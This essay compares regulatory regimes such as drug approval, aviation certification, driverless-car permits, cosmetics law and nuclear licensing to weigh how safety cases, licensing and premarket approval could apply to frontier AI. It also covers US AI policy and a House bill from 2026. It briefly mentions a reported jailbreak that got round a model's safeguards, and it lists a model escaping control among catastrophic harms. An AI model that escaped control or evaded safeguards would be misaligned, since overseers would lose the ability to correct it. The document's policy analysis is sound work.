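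The firms are easier to identify, at least at the frontier. The United States has only a handful of frontier developers, and the largest now have staff who write safety reports. Smaller companies that adapt these models for hospitals or banks are harder to track. Their decisions also affect the risk, but they often don't know enough about the underlying model to test it properly. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that such companies might need approval too.

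Measuring the risk remains the biggest problem. Toxicologists know that many drugs harm the liver, and they can detect the damage and estimate how often it happens. For AI, Carpenter and Ezell distinguish two kinds of ignorance. In the first, people can name a possible disaster but cannot estimate its probability. In the second, they have not thought of the disaster at all, as when financial regulators tested banks and mortgage companies before 2008 but did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

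Tests of what models can do have improved since 2024, especially for cyberattacks. But a test showing that a model can break into a network does not measure how many people will use it to do so, or how much damage they will cause. Drug regulators have a similar problem with slow diseases, and often accept a stand-in, such as a shrinking tumour, instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. Researchers can check whether the stand-in predicts survival by following patients for years, but they cannot wait for pandemics to check whether a model's score on a pathogen test predicts harm.

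The regulator also needs to know that the tests took place and what they found. A drug trial is hard to hide because it involves hospitals, doctors, patients and a registration with the FDA, whereas Alder can test a model overnight on its own computers and delete the results. In 2026 outside evaluators examined OpenAI's internal system, but only with the company's consent. A law could require such access, so this condition seems achievable, though nobody has met it yet. Oversight can take a large staff. For banks, US government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022.

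Officials would find it easier to notice a company developing a new model than using one privately. Training a frontier model takes a huge, expensive data centre that uses a lot of electricity. Once training ends, the company can copy and use the model without doing anything so conspicuous. Drug regulators get help from insurers, who normally refuse to pay for a medicine that is not on their lists, but nobody plays that role when Alder's engineers use an unapproved model to write code.

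Carpenter and Ezell's last condition is an industry small enough to supervise. The American frontier AI industry currently meets it, but the global industry does not, because a US agency has no authority over a Chinese company that trains a model at home and publishes the weights. Carpenter and Ezell point out that European drug regulation was once less strict than American regulation and became stricter over time, the opposite of the competition to loosen rules that some people fear.

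### A complete scheme for AI

Some of these problems come from copying the FDA too closely. *Certified Safe* instead mostly copies the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which works with manufacturers from early in an aircraft's design. *Certified Safe* also gives the fullest account of how approval could work for frontier AI, under a hypothetical Federal AI Administration.

Suppose Alder is planning Alder-4. It first tells the agency how much computation it expects to use. If the total is below 10²⁶ operations, the agency will usually take no further action. No known model had passed that threshold in 2024, but outside estimates put xAI's Grok 3, released in early 2025, above it.

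If Alder-4 is above the threshold, Alder has to apply for permission to train it. A board of officials and independent experts examines the design, the training schedule, the safety measures and the security of the data centres. Alder also has to predict how well the model will score on tests at several points during training, and justify the predictions. It has a reason to be accurate, because if it predicts too much ability it will have to pay for safeguards it doesn't need, and if it predicts too little the agency may pause the training when the model does better than expected.

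Officials monitor the run and can stop it. *Certified Safe* gives the example of a model that matches the best in the world a third of the way through training and is likely to improve much further. Meanwhile, the agency lists the requirements for release, and Alder plans a test for each one. Aviation requirements can be very specific. Emergency lights must stay bright enough for ten minutes after an emergency landing, and a flight attendant must be able to enter the cockpit if the pilots become incapacitated. The FAA adds special conditions for unusual aircraft, and the Airbus A380 had 32.

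Once training ends, Alder runs the tests and submits the results as they come in. Some requirements will be too abstract for a single test. For these, Alder would write a small safety case, a structured argument that might use Goal Structuring Notation. Officials get full access to the model and repeat a sample of the tests without telling Alder which ones. If Alder-4 fails a requirement, Alder can change the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask to release it more narrowly, for example only to vetted customers.

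The approval lists the conditions under which Alder may release the model, and any other release is illegal. Alder must then keep testing the model and report incidents, but does not need to renew the approval. Alder may not begin any stage until the agency has agreed, even if the agency does not respond.

This scheme deals with several of Carpenter and Ezell's conditions. Officials know which model they are approving because they have followed it since before training, and the threshold keeps the number of applications small. Overlapping the planning with months of training also saves time. But the report rates five of twelve practical problems as "deep", meaning the scheme will not work well without much more research. These are secret or unauthorised use of a model, writing a complete list of requirements, showing that a model meets them, keeping the computation threshold up to date, and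 avoiding delays that would make the United States lose its lead in AI.

The list of requirements seems the most serious of these, and *Certified Safe* describes it as perhaps the greatest threat to the whole idea. The FAA's rules draw on decades of experience with aircraft, including crashes. Anyone writing a list for AI would have to imagine many of the dangers in advance, and a model could pass every test on the list and still be dangerous in a way the list didn't cover.

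Another weakness of the threshold is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, and computation keeps getting cheaper. According to one projection in the report, training a model as capable as those at the threshold would cost about $1 million by 2028, down from over $150 million in 2024. The agency would miss some of these models if it raised the threshold, but would have to review far more applications if it lowered the threshold to catch them.

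The report rates secret training a "shallow" problem, partly because the 2023 executive order required owners of large data centres to report their location and capacity. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so even the report's more optimistic grades may need revising.

### Can officials judge a frontier model?

Premarket approval depends heavily on the officials who run it. A reader who cannot follow a safety case can ask for a better one, but an approval official eventually has to approve or refuse the model. Critics doubt that a government could hire enough people able to make that decision. *Certified Safe* cites figures from around 2020 showing that about 5 per cent of people with doctorates in AI worked for government, compared with 15 per cent of Americans overall. The FAA's certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, scientists, inspectors, test pilots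 and other experts.

The report answers that the agency would have only a few applications to consider at a time, and could hire university researchers for particular projects. It would also see every company's results, including failures that no company would reveal to its rivals, and could build a private collection of tests. That collection could become a large advantage, but it would take years to develop, and the agency would have to make its first decisions without it.

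Another suggestion is to let trusted developers do more of the work, so that only a few senior officials would need rare technical skills. This is risky. The FAA had 1,400 experts and still relied heavily on Boeing's own employees when it certified the 737 MAX. Boeing concealed information about a flight-control system, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. *Certified Safe* praises the FAA, citing only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That count leaves out both crashes, which happened in Indonesia and Ethiopia, although the FAA had approved the aircraft.

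Competing private regulators might pay better salaries than a government, but *Certified Safe* expresses doubt that a handful of developers could support a competitive market. Private regulators would also have little reason to share what they learned, and developers would have to trust small firms with their most valuable secrets.

Officials may not need to understand a model as well as its developers do. Kelsey did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects. She only had to see that Merrell's evidence was too weak, and the law let her keep asking for more. An official could notice that both employees who wrote Alder's 30 solutions had trained at the same firm, and send the application back, without knowing how to build a model.

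This works better for refusing a model than for approving one. To approve Alder-3, the official has to recognise when the evidence is good enough, and a cautious official who cannot tell may keep finding gaps. The rule on silence then determines who bears the consequences of the shortage of skill. If silence counts as refusal, Alder and its customers wait, but if it counts as approval, an overworked office could let a dangerous model through without anyone having judged it.

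## Whether each can exist without the others

The country where Alder trains its models is invented, so it can adopt any one of the four ideas without the others. Real legislatures may find the ideas harder to separate once companies, officials and judges have to work with them. One way to find out is to look for laws that contain one idea but not another. For example, a law that requires a safety case but lets the company proceed without approval shows that safety cases can exist without approval. Showing that approval can exist without a safety case would take a separate example.

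### One driverless car, three sets of rules

The same driverless car can come under quite different rules in San Francisco and in Austin.

Federal law applies in both cities and relies on self-certification, in which the maker declares that its product meets the rules. Under *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 228.00*, nobody may sell a vehicle for public roads unless its maker certifies that it meets federal safety standards or has an exemption. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes those standards. European authorities approve each new type of car before sale, but NHTSA does not. It can test and investigate vehicles afterwards and order a recall, but if the maker contests the recall in court, the government has to prove that the vehicle is defective.

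Self-certification works well for a braking distance standard because manufacturers can measure the distance. No federal standard yet covers how well an automated system drives. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants objective tests so that a manufacturer can "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements", according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). He hopes to finish these standards before President Trump's term ends.

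Meanwhile, companies have written safety cases that federal officials can't require. UL 4600, a voluntary standard that the standards organisation UL published in 2020, lists what a safety case for a driverless vehicle should cover but lets the company choose how much risk is acceptable. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, published its safety case framework in 2021, and the robotaxi company Waymo published its own in 2023. In spring 2025 Aurora finished its case for trucks with nobody on board and began running them between Dallas and Houston, without needing any official to accept the case first. Within weeks Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, PACCAR, because some of the parts were prototypes. Aurora said that safety didn't require one.

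California requires a safety case for autonomous vehicles. Under rules it adopted in April 2026, a company must test its vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to deploy them commercially. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the minimum distance for each testing stage as 50,000 miles for ordinary vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. According to California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the application must describe a safety case that covers matters such as equipment faults, cybersecurity and the safety of the AI. The DMV approves the application only if the company's testing has satisfied it that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. The law firm Covington, in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty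 Deployment* (2026), points out that the rules don't define that term.

The Californian permit is both a licence and a product approval. Like a licence, it belongs to a manufacturer and lasts until the department withdraws it or the company gives it up. The department can also shrink the company's fleet or limit its hours as a milder penalty. But the permit covers only certain vehicles used in certain ways, as a product approval does. A company needs a fresh approval to add a new model, raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, or drive on different days of the week.

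The power to withdraw permission can matter more than the power to grant it. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her along the road. About three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented safety information. The suspension stopped Cruise's driverless service in the state, while the company's federal recall required a software change to 950 cars.

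Texas has licensing but little of the other three ideas. Since 28 May 2026 a company has needed an authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially there. According to Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the application consists mostly of acknowledging a list of statements, for example that the vehicle can obey traffic law, carries a recording device and can bring itself to a safe state if its driving system fails. The list doesn't include a safety case. The authorisation is free and never expires, and the company can add vehicles to its fleet list later. The state can restrict or revoke the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public, and it opened a public complaint process in June, according to Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026).

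Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, shows how the Texan and federal rules fit together. The enthusiast site Tesla Mag, in *Robotaxis sans volant* (2026), counted 463 Cybercabs on the Texas register on 25 October. By then NHTSA was investigating the model's lack of ordinary controls, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*. Tesla had certified the car and Texas had authorised the company, so officials first examined the design after the cars were on the road. Most states that allow such vehicles have rules closer to Texas's than to California's, and FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* counts at least 26 with less prescriptive rules than California's.

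### Proof without permission

A cosmetics company in the United States must have evidence that its product is safe, but it doesn't have to wait for anyone to review that evidence before selling the product. Under the Modernization of Cosmetics Regulation Act of 2022, the company named on the label must keep records with enough evidence for qualified experts to be reasonably certain that the product is safe. The Act also sets a rough threshold for harm, since minor, temporary skin irritation in some users doesn't make a product unsafe.

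A firm that has sold a face cream for three years without a complaint is breaking the law if it has never tested the cream or looked up research on its ingredients. To take the firm to court, the government would have to show that the evidence is inadequate, but not that the cream has hurt anyone. Before the Act, a firm without evidence could legally sell the cream with a label warning that nobody had determined its safety.

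The law does not require a safety case. Ordinary laboratory tests and published reviews of the ingredients can be enough, and the company doesn't have to arrange them into an argument or send them to the FDA. Larger companies register their factories and list their products, but listing a product doesn't mean anyone has approved it. Factory registration is somewhat like a licence, because the FDA can suspend it if a factory's products are likely to cause serious harm.

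Premarket approval can exist without licensing. A company generally may not put a new colouring in lipstick until the FDA has approved it for that use, and the company seeking approval has to show that the colouring is safe. Once the FDA has approved it, other companies may use it too. The approval applies to the colouring and doesn't restrict who may sell lipstick.

### Permission without a safety argument

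A candidate for a driving licence carries a burden of proof, because she must show an examiner that she can steer, stop and read signs, and she fails if the examiner is unconvinced. But she only has to prove skill. Nobody estimates the chance that she will kill someone or compares it with a limit.

The difference matters because newly licensed teenagers crash far more often per mile than middle-aged drivers. If the state required each candidate to prove that she was no riskier than the average adult driver, it would have to refuse most 17-year-olds, including careful ones. Instead, it accepts the extra risk and deals with it through measures such as insurance, penalties and, in many places, limits on driving at night.

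### Waiting for an answer that may never come

Large company mergers in the United States face a mandatory wait but don't need government approval. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, the companies must notify two federal agencies and then usually wait 30 days. If the agencies ask for more information, as they do in only a few percent of deals, the wait extends until some time after the companies supply it. If the agencies do nothing by the end of the wait, the companies may merge.

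An agency that opposes a merger must persuade a court to block it. Suppose the two largest coach operators in a region want to combine. Under a 1990 ruling by a federal appeals court, the government would usually begin by showing that the merged company would hold most of the market. The operators would then have to produce evidence that its market share is misleading, perhaps because a railway competes on the same routes. But the burden of persuasion stays with the government, so if the judge finds the evidence evenly balanced, the merger goes ahead.

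Some dietary supplements go through a similar process. Under a 1994 law, a company that wants to sell a supplement containing an ingredient new to the American market must usually notify the FDA 75 days beforehand and send the evidence that led it to expect the product to be safe. The FDA can write back with objections, but it does not approve or refuse the supplement. If it doesn't reply, the company may start selling, though the lack of a reply doesn't mean the FDA has found the product safe.

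If the government later tries to remove the supplement, the law puts the burden of proof on the government for every part of its case. But for a new ingredient, the government can meet that burden by showing that there is too little information to give reasonable assurance of safety. Missing evidence can therefore hurt a supplement company much as it hurts the maker of the face cream, even though one law puts the burden on the government and the other is known for putting it on the company. A supplement company is better protected if it uses an old ingredient, because the government then has to show that the product poses a significant or unreasonable risk. The FDA banned ephedra, an old herbal stimulant, in 2004 after years of reports of heart attacks and strokes, and had to defend the ban in court against a manufacturer.

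### Everything at once

British nuclear sites combine all four ideas. Only a company may hold a nuclear site licence, and it can't transfer the licence. The Office for Nuclear Regulation attaches 36 standard conditions to each licence, including a requirement to write and maintain safety cases. Operators must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In a criminal trial over this duty, the operator has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more, whereas the prosecution normally has to prove its whole case.

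Even with a licence and a safety case, the company has to stop at certain points until the ONR consents to the next step. The company building Hinkley Point C, a power station in Somerset, got its site licence in 2012 but needed separate consent in 2017 to pour the first concrete that mattered for nuclear safety. Operators also typically need consent to restart a reactor after a planned maintenance shutdown. The ONR can use these points to make the company fix a weak part of its safety case before it pours a foundation or restarts a reactor.

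| Regime | Who must prove what? | In what form? | Who may take part? | Who decides on each product, and when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless vehicles, US federal law | Government must prove a defect | Maker's certificate; safety case optional | Any maker that certifies its vehicles | Nobody before sale; NHTSA can act later |
| Driverless vehicles, California | Maker must satisfy the state | Safety case and test results | Permit holders | The state, before deployment and some later changes |
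| Driverless vehicles, Texas | State must find a danger before it acts | Company's declaration | Authorised companies | Nobody before use |
| US cosmetics | Maker must have proof of safety | Any evidence that experts would accept | Anyone, though larger firms must register | Nobody, except for colourings |
| Driving licence | Candidate must show skill | Driving test | Licence holders | Nobody; the licence covers every journey |
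| Large US mergers | Government must prove harm to competition | Companies' filing, then evidence in court | Any company | A court, if the government sues |
| New dietary ingredients, US | Government must prove danger or too little information | Notice with supporting evidence | Any company | Nobody; sales may begin after 75 days |
| British nuclear sites | Operator must show that it has done all that is reasonably practicable | Safety case | Site licence holders | The ONR, at set points |

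No case in the table requires an official's approval while leaving the burden of proof on the government. Merger review is a gate where the government has the burden, but companies don't need anyone's approval to pass it. Where companies do need an official's approval, in California and at British nuclear sites, they also have to convince the official. That might be a coincidence in a small sample, or approval might always put the burden on the applicant.

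### Does every gate put the burden on somebody?

Some people argue that any law requiring approval before a company can proceed also decides who bears the burden of proof, whether or not the legislators noticed. They often start with the case where the authority never replies to an application, because the legislature has to choose whether the company may then proceed.

The argument treats a regulator's failure to answer the same as its finding that the evidence is inconclusive. Some laws have treated them differently. Under the 1938 drug law that nearly let thalidomide through, a company could sell its drug if the FDA did not answer in time, but the FDA could refuse an application that contained too little evidence of safety. American film censorship did the reverse after the Supreme Court's 1965 ruling. A cinema had to wait a short time for the censor's answer before showing a new film,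 but a censor who wanted to ban it had to justify the ban in court.

The film example also shows that approval can exist with the burden of proof on the government, so the combination missing from the table is possible. It is rare, though, and courts imposed it on film censors to protect free speech. Legislatures usually require approval for products they distrust, so they seldom put the burden on the government.

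In American law on industrial chemicals, the two choices changed together. A 1976 law required manufacturers to notify the EPA 90 days before making a new chemical, and they could begin if the EPA did nothing. In 2016 Congress required manufacturers to wait for an EPA finding, and required the EPA to restrict any chemical it lacked the information to judge. If the EPA missed its deadline, it had to refund the manufacturer's fee, but the manufacturer still couldn't begin.

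Rules for withdrawing a permission must also say what happens if no decision is made in time, and the outcome can be the opposite of the one for a first application. In Texas, a company that loses its driverless vehicle authorisation can ask for a hearing. If the hearing doesn't take place within 60 days of the department's request for one, the company gets its authorisation back at once, according to Texas DMV. In California, a company must wait for its first permit, and an application that is still incomplete after a year expires. But California DMV's rules delay a suspension given with advance notice if the company has asked for a hearing and it isn't finished in time. An immediate suspension for an imminent hazard takes effect regardless.

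The people who link gates to the burden of proof do have a practical point. Waiting costs money, so a long enough wait can have much the same effect as putting the burden on the company. If Alder loses a million dollars for every day that Alder-3 stays off the market, it will send the authority whatever evidence might speed things up, even if the law puts the burden on the authority. In merger review, the government has the burden in court, but companies often abandon a deal soon after the government sues because their financing may expire or their best employees may leave before a judge can rule.

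### Is a burden idle if nobody rules on it?

The face cream law is open to the opposite complaint, that a burden of proof means nothing without approval before sale. The FDA can demand a company's safety records only if it reasonably believes that the product is likely to threaten serious harm or death, so it will never see most of them. If nobody checks the file, a company that keeps an empty one seems to be in the same position as a company with no duty to keep one.

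American truckers have made a similar complaint about driverless lorries. The BUILD America 250 Act, a transport bill, would have required makers of automated commercial vehicles to write a safety case showing that their vehicles are at least as safe as ones with human drivers. The case would have had to cover, for example, how the lorry recognises school buses, according to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*. But the maker would then have certified its own compliance, as the law firm Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* explains. The bill would therefore have made a safety case compulsory without requiring anyone to approve it.

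The Trucker's *Highway Reauthorization 2026* reports wide criticism that the bill would let manufacturers certify their own products without proper government testing. It compares the plan with the electronic devices that log drivers' hours, which are also certified by their makers. The federal regulator has repeatedly removed such devices from its approved list because they didn't meet the requirements. The small truckers' association OOIDA also opposed a different bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, for lacking independent safety verification, according to FreightWaves' *Congress Wants to Put Driverless 80,000-Pound Trucks on the Road* (2026).

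Neither bill became law. A House committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act by 62 votes to 2, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026), but the full House never voted on it. As the 11 December deadline approached, Congress would probably extend the existing law instead, according to Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026). Federal law therefore still doesn't require a safety case for any driverless vehicle.

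The usual reply to this complaint is that requiring approval in advance is only one way to check. An American taxpayer, for example, can claim a deduction without asking permission, but if audited generally has to prove it with records or lose it. The IRS audits fewer than one in a hundred individual returns, yet people still keep their receipts, because those caught without them have to pay.

How often someone has to check depends on the penalty. Suppose the tests for a face cream cost $40,000, and a company caught without them would lose $2 million in fines, destroyed stock and lost sales. A company that cares only about money will pay for the tests if its chance of being caught is above 2 per cent. If the FDA looks at only one product in a thousand, the loss would have to be $40 million. A famous brand might well lose that much. But a small seller with $100,000 of stock could close the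 business and start another, so the burden of proving safety has almost no effect on it.

Lawsuits provide limited help. A customer who sues over a rash normally has to prove that the cream caused it, whatever the cosmetics law requires the company to keep on file. An empty file would help her argue that the company was careless, but not that the cream, rather than her new detergent, caused the rash.

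These checks work best when failures are common, visible and small enough to repair. Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, Claims Journal reports. The failure was visible, and new software could correct it. If the failure is an engineered pandemic, an inspector who finds the empty file afterwards is too late to prevent it, and no fine a company could pay would cover the damage. A rule that puts the burden on Alder but never makes it show the evidence before release would be weakest for the risks that worry people most.

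The complaint is right that somebody has to check the evidence, but the authority could do that before a disaster without approving each release. It could inspect Alder's file every six months, or pay outside experts to examine a random selection of models.

### Does writing a safety case mean accepting the burden?

A company that writes a safety case appears to accept at least one part of the burden of proof, the burden of production. It has to gather evidence, and any claim it leaves unsupported counts as a gap in its argument.

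Aurora had accepted no such duty. It wrote its safety case voluntarily and could have stopped halfway without breaking any federal rule. If a reader had found a claim without evidence, the trucks could still have left Dallas. Waymo could likewise have lowered its own standard of acceptable risk the day after publishing it. An author can use a convention for writing good arguments to see when a claim needs more support, but the convention doesn't give anyone else the right to see that support or to stop the trucks.

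Voluntary documents also tend to be less informative. NHTSA has invited companies to publish safety assessments for nearly a decade. According to Covington, the agency neither approves nor comments on them, and manufacturers have mostly submitted general descriptions of their products. UL 4600 is a much better template, but a company that uses it still decides how much of the result outsiders may read.

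The argument is stronger when the law requires a safety case. A company that must submit one has to produce evidence, but it doesn't necessarily have to persuade anyone. If Congress had passed the BUILD America 250 Act, a lorry maker would have had to write down its argument and certify its own vehicle. Sidley asks how regulators would judge whether such an argument was good enough. They would probably have had to find fault with it after the lorry was on the road. In California, the maker has to convince the department before deployment. Both require a safety case, but if the evidence were evenly balanced, only California's rule would keep the vehicle off the road.

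Publishing a safety case can still create obligations indirectly. If Alder claims that its model can't help a novice make a pathogen, and its own tests suggest otherwise, it may face lawsuits from customers or investors who relied on the claim. Under the Californian rules, misrepresenting safety information is grounds for an immediate suspension. But these obligations only require Alder to be honest about the evidence, and it could avoid most of them by publishing nothing.

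### Which ideas lean on each other

Of the four ideas, affirmative safety and premarket approval depend on each other the most. Each can exist alone: the cosmetics law imposes a burden of proof without approval, and approval can exist without a burden on the applicant, as in film censorship. But each is much weaker alone when a mistake can't be reversed. Without approval, the proof may go unexamined until after the harm. If officials must prove a model dangerous to refuse it, they depend on evidence that the company has little reason to collect.

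Affirmative safety and the safety case depend on each other less when harm is common enough to count. A face cream maker can test the cream on a few hundred volunteers and count the rashes. Traffic deaths are too rare for this. Americans suffer roughly one death for every 80 million miles they drive, so a company would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers. California's two testing stages total 100,000 miles for an ordinary car, about one part in 2,500 of that distance. Testing can reveal common faults, but to show that rare ones are absent, a company has to rely mostly on simulations and engineering analysis, and explain why they are enough. This is effectively a safety case, and it would probably have appeared in California's rules even if nobody had invented the term.

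Premarket approval can exist without a safety case if the authority already knows which tests to ask for, as drug regulators usually do. Otherwise the authority needs the company to explain its choices. A safety case can also exist without approval, as Aurora's did, but then its quality depends on how honest and careful its authors are, unless a customer, an insurer or a court examines it.

Licensing is the easiest of the four to separate from the others, because it concerns who may act. A driving licence requires no argument about risk, and the Texan authorisation for driverless cars requires hardly any evidence. But a licence alone does little until something goes wrong. Texan officials have no safety case on file to compare with a driverless car's behaviour, so they depend mainly on complaints, crashes and what they learn from other regulators.

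Licensing and approval are clearly different in form. The FDA must approve colourings, for example, but lipstick companies need no licence. The two become hard to separate when a product changes after release. A colouring stays the same for decades, so one approval can last. But Alder may update its model every week, so the authority would have to keep ruling on updates or let its approval go out of date. California lists the changes that need a new approval and controls the rest through its power over the company that holds the permit.

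## AI laws and proposals sorted by the four questions

Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, went offline in June 2026 because of a US government restriction. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order on advanced AI that expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Critics replied that the government was licensing AI anyway. To judge that claim, and claims about the bills that followed, it helps to ask the same four questions about each measure: who has to prove what, in what form, who may take part, and who can stop a model.

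### The order of 2 June

The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) concerns models that are unusually good at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Trump gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, let the government examine the model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get early access.

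The 30 days of government access come before the developer gives the model to its other trusted partners, such as a utility that wants to fix its software before attackers find the holes. People often describe them as 30 days before release, but the order sets no interval before public release. If Alder showed Alder-4 to the government on 1 March, it could give the model to its partners on 31 March and to everyone else the same day. A draft from May would have allowed the government 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some industry officials wanted 14.

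When the 30 days end, officials need not reach a conclusion, and an unfavourable one has no legal effect. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* fairly describes the order as giving the government an "early look" at powerful models. Participation is voluntary, nobody has to prove anything, and officials cannot use the order to stop a release.

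The law firm Ropes & Gray expects the voluntary arrangement to become more like a requirement. If most developers take part, one that stays out may face informal pressure. Because the criteria are secret, a company may also not know in advance whether its model is covered. Even the firm's own lawyers, after stressing that the order is voluntary, refer to the "requirement" that developers give the government access.

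The denial of licensing also applies only to what section 3 authorises. Section 5 does not change any authority that other laws already give to federal agencies, and the Commerce Department already had authority over exports.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

According to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the department reportedly imposed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June. The controls barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using the models, but did not formally take the models off the market. Anthropic said the ban was so complicated to enforce that it had to shut the models down for everyone. Fable 5 came back with new safeguards that limit what it can do and send more requests to weaker models.

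*The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". Londoño writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes approval schemes for AI. By his account, officials relied on verbal evidence, with no report of an expert evaluation, after another private company warned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get the controls lifted, and the public learned about the jailbreak claims only from the press. Londoño also dislikes the FDA's drug approval process, but he points out that the agency at least has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks.

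The controls resembled a ban on particular products after release. They were not licensing in the strict sense, because they applied to two models and did not restrict the rest of Anthropic's work. To get them lifted, Anthropic had to satisfy officials who had not published a standard, so it carried something like a burden of proof without knowing what it had to prove. That is arguably worse for a developer than a licence with written conditions.

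Londoño's claim that companies that refuse the voluntary tests are likely to face retaliation has less support. Anthropic says it worked with officials to test the model and that they assured it the model was safe. The framework in Trump's order was also not due until August. If Anthropic is right, a company can cooperate and still lose its product overnight, which supports Londoño's complaint about unpredictability but not his claim about retaliation.

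The government also has a reasonable case. Officials who believe that foreign hackers can get round a model's safeguards may not have time to commission a report, since any delay gives the hackers more time. They lifted the controls within three weeks, and the model returned with stronger safeguards, as one would hope after a temporary safety measure. The rule imposed on Anthropic also covered foreigners inside the country, but American export law has long treated showing controlled technology to a foreign national as a kind of export, even within the United States.

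An earlier dispute makes the government's motives hard to judge. In February the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company asked for limits on the use of its models in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Anthropic sued. Harris and Cho report that one court permanently barred the government from using one of its designations, partly because it was unconstitutional, but that an appeals court let a second one stand. A published explanation of the June controls would have let outsiders check whether the controls were connected to this dispute.

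OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-5.6 after a reported request from the White House. The request had no legal force, but OpenAI had seen Fable 5 disappear and might well have treated the request as an order.

### A licence for the verifiers

On 23 July Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would write federal oversight of frontier models into law. The press release from Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), calls the framework "risk-based". *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) similarly describes obligations that depend on what a system can do.

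The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill, sorts developers by computation and money instead. A frontier developer is one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large" one also takes in more than $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A "very large" one takes in more than $5 billion and spends at least $10 billion. The bill would not cover a cheaply trained model, even if it could help someone build a weapon.

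Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model by the time the model is released, including the results of any risk assessments. Large developers would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly outside audit. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, large developers must "register" with a new under secretary of commerce. Under the bill's stronger wording, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current statement on file and a paid fee.

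In practice this is a notification, though it sounds like a licence. The statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contact details, and the bill gives the under secretary no ground for refusing it. A lawyer might still argue that it is a licence, since the Administrative Procedure Act counts some registrations as licences. The fine for operating without filing the statement is $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, which is small for a company spending $1 billion on AI.

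The bill's real licences go to independent verification organisations, the outside bodies that check the very large developers. To get a licence, such a body has to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry and submit a plan of tests and methods that the under secretary finds adequate. No other party in the bill has to prove its case before it starts work.

The under secretary must also revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. That gives verifiers a good reason to report their doubts. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because victims could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

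The verifier sees the developer's unredacted records and reports to the developer and the government at least every six months. If it recommends changes, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about them, and the verifier then has a week to say whether that is enough. The verifier cannot stop a release. The bill fines a developer that doesn't reply, but it doesn't expressly forbid releasing a model after the verifier has called the response inadequate. The under secretary could write rules that require some corrections.

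The checks might also start late. Very large developers don't need a verifier until one year after the under secretary first licenses one that can take on a client. If the office took three years to issue its first licence, nobody would need verification for four years.

Verifiers judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, much as the FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks. This test can permit far more danger than a fixed limit. Suppose a verifier values a model's benefits at $200 billion and estimates a 1 per cent chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes, even though the chance of disaster is 1,000 times the limit of one in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues suggested for the gravest risks.

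### How Commerce could halt a model

The bill would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power goes further than premarket approval in one respect, because it covers models that a company is still training or uses only in-house.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come about in one of a few ways, such as help with a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack, or a model escaping control. Read literally, "imminent" covers a present risk even if the disaster itself isn't near. A model that could help someone release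 a pathogen in two years' time might qualify today, though a judge might well read the word more narrowly.

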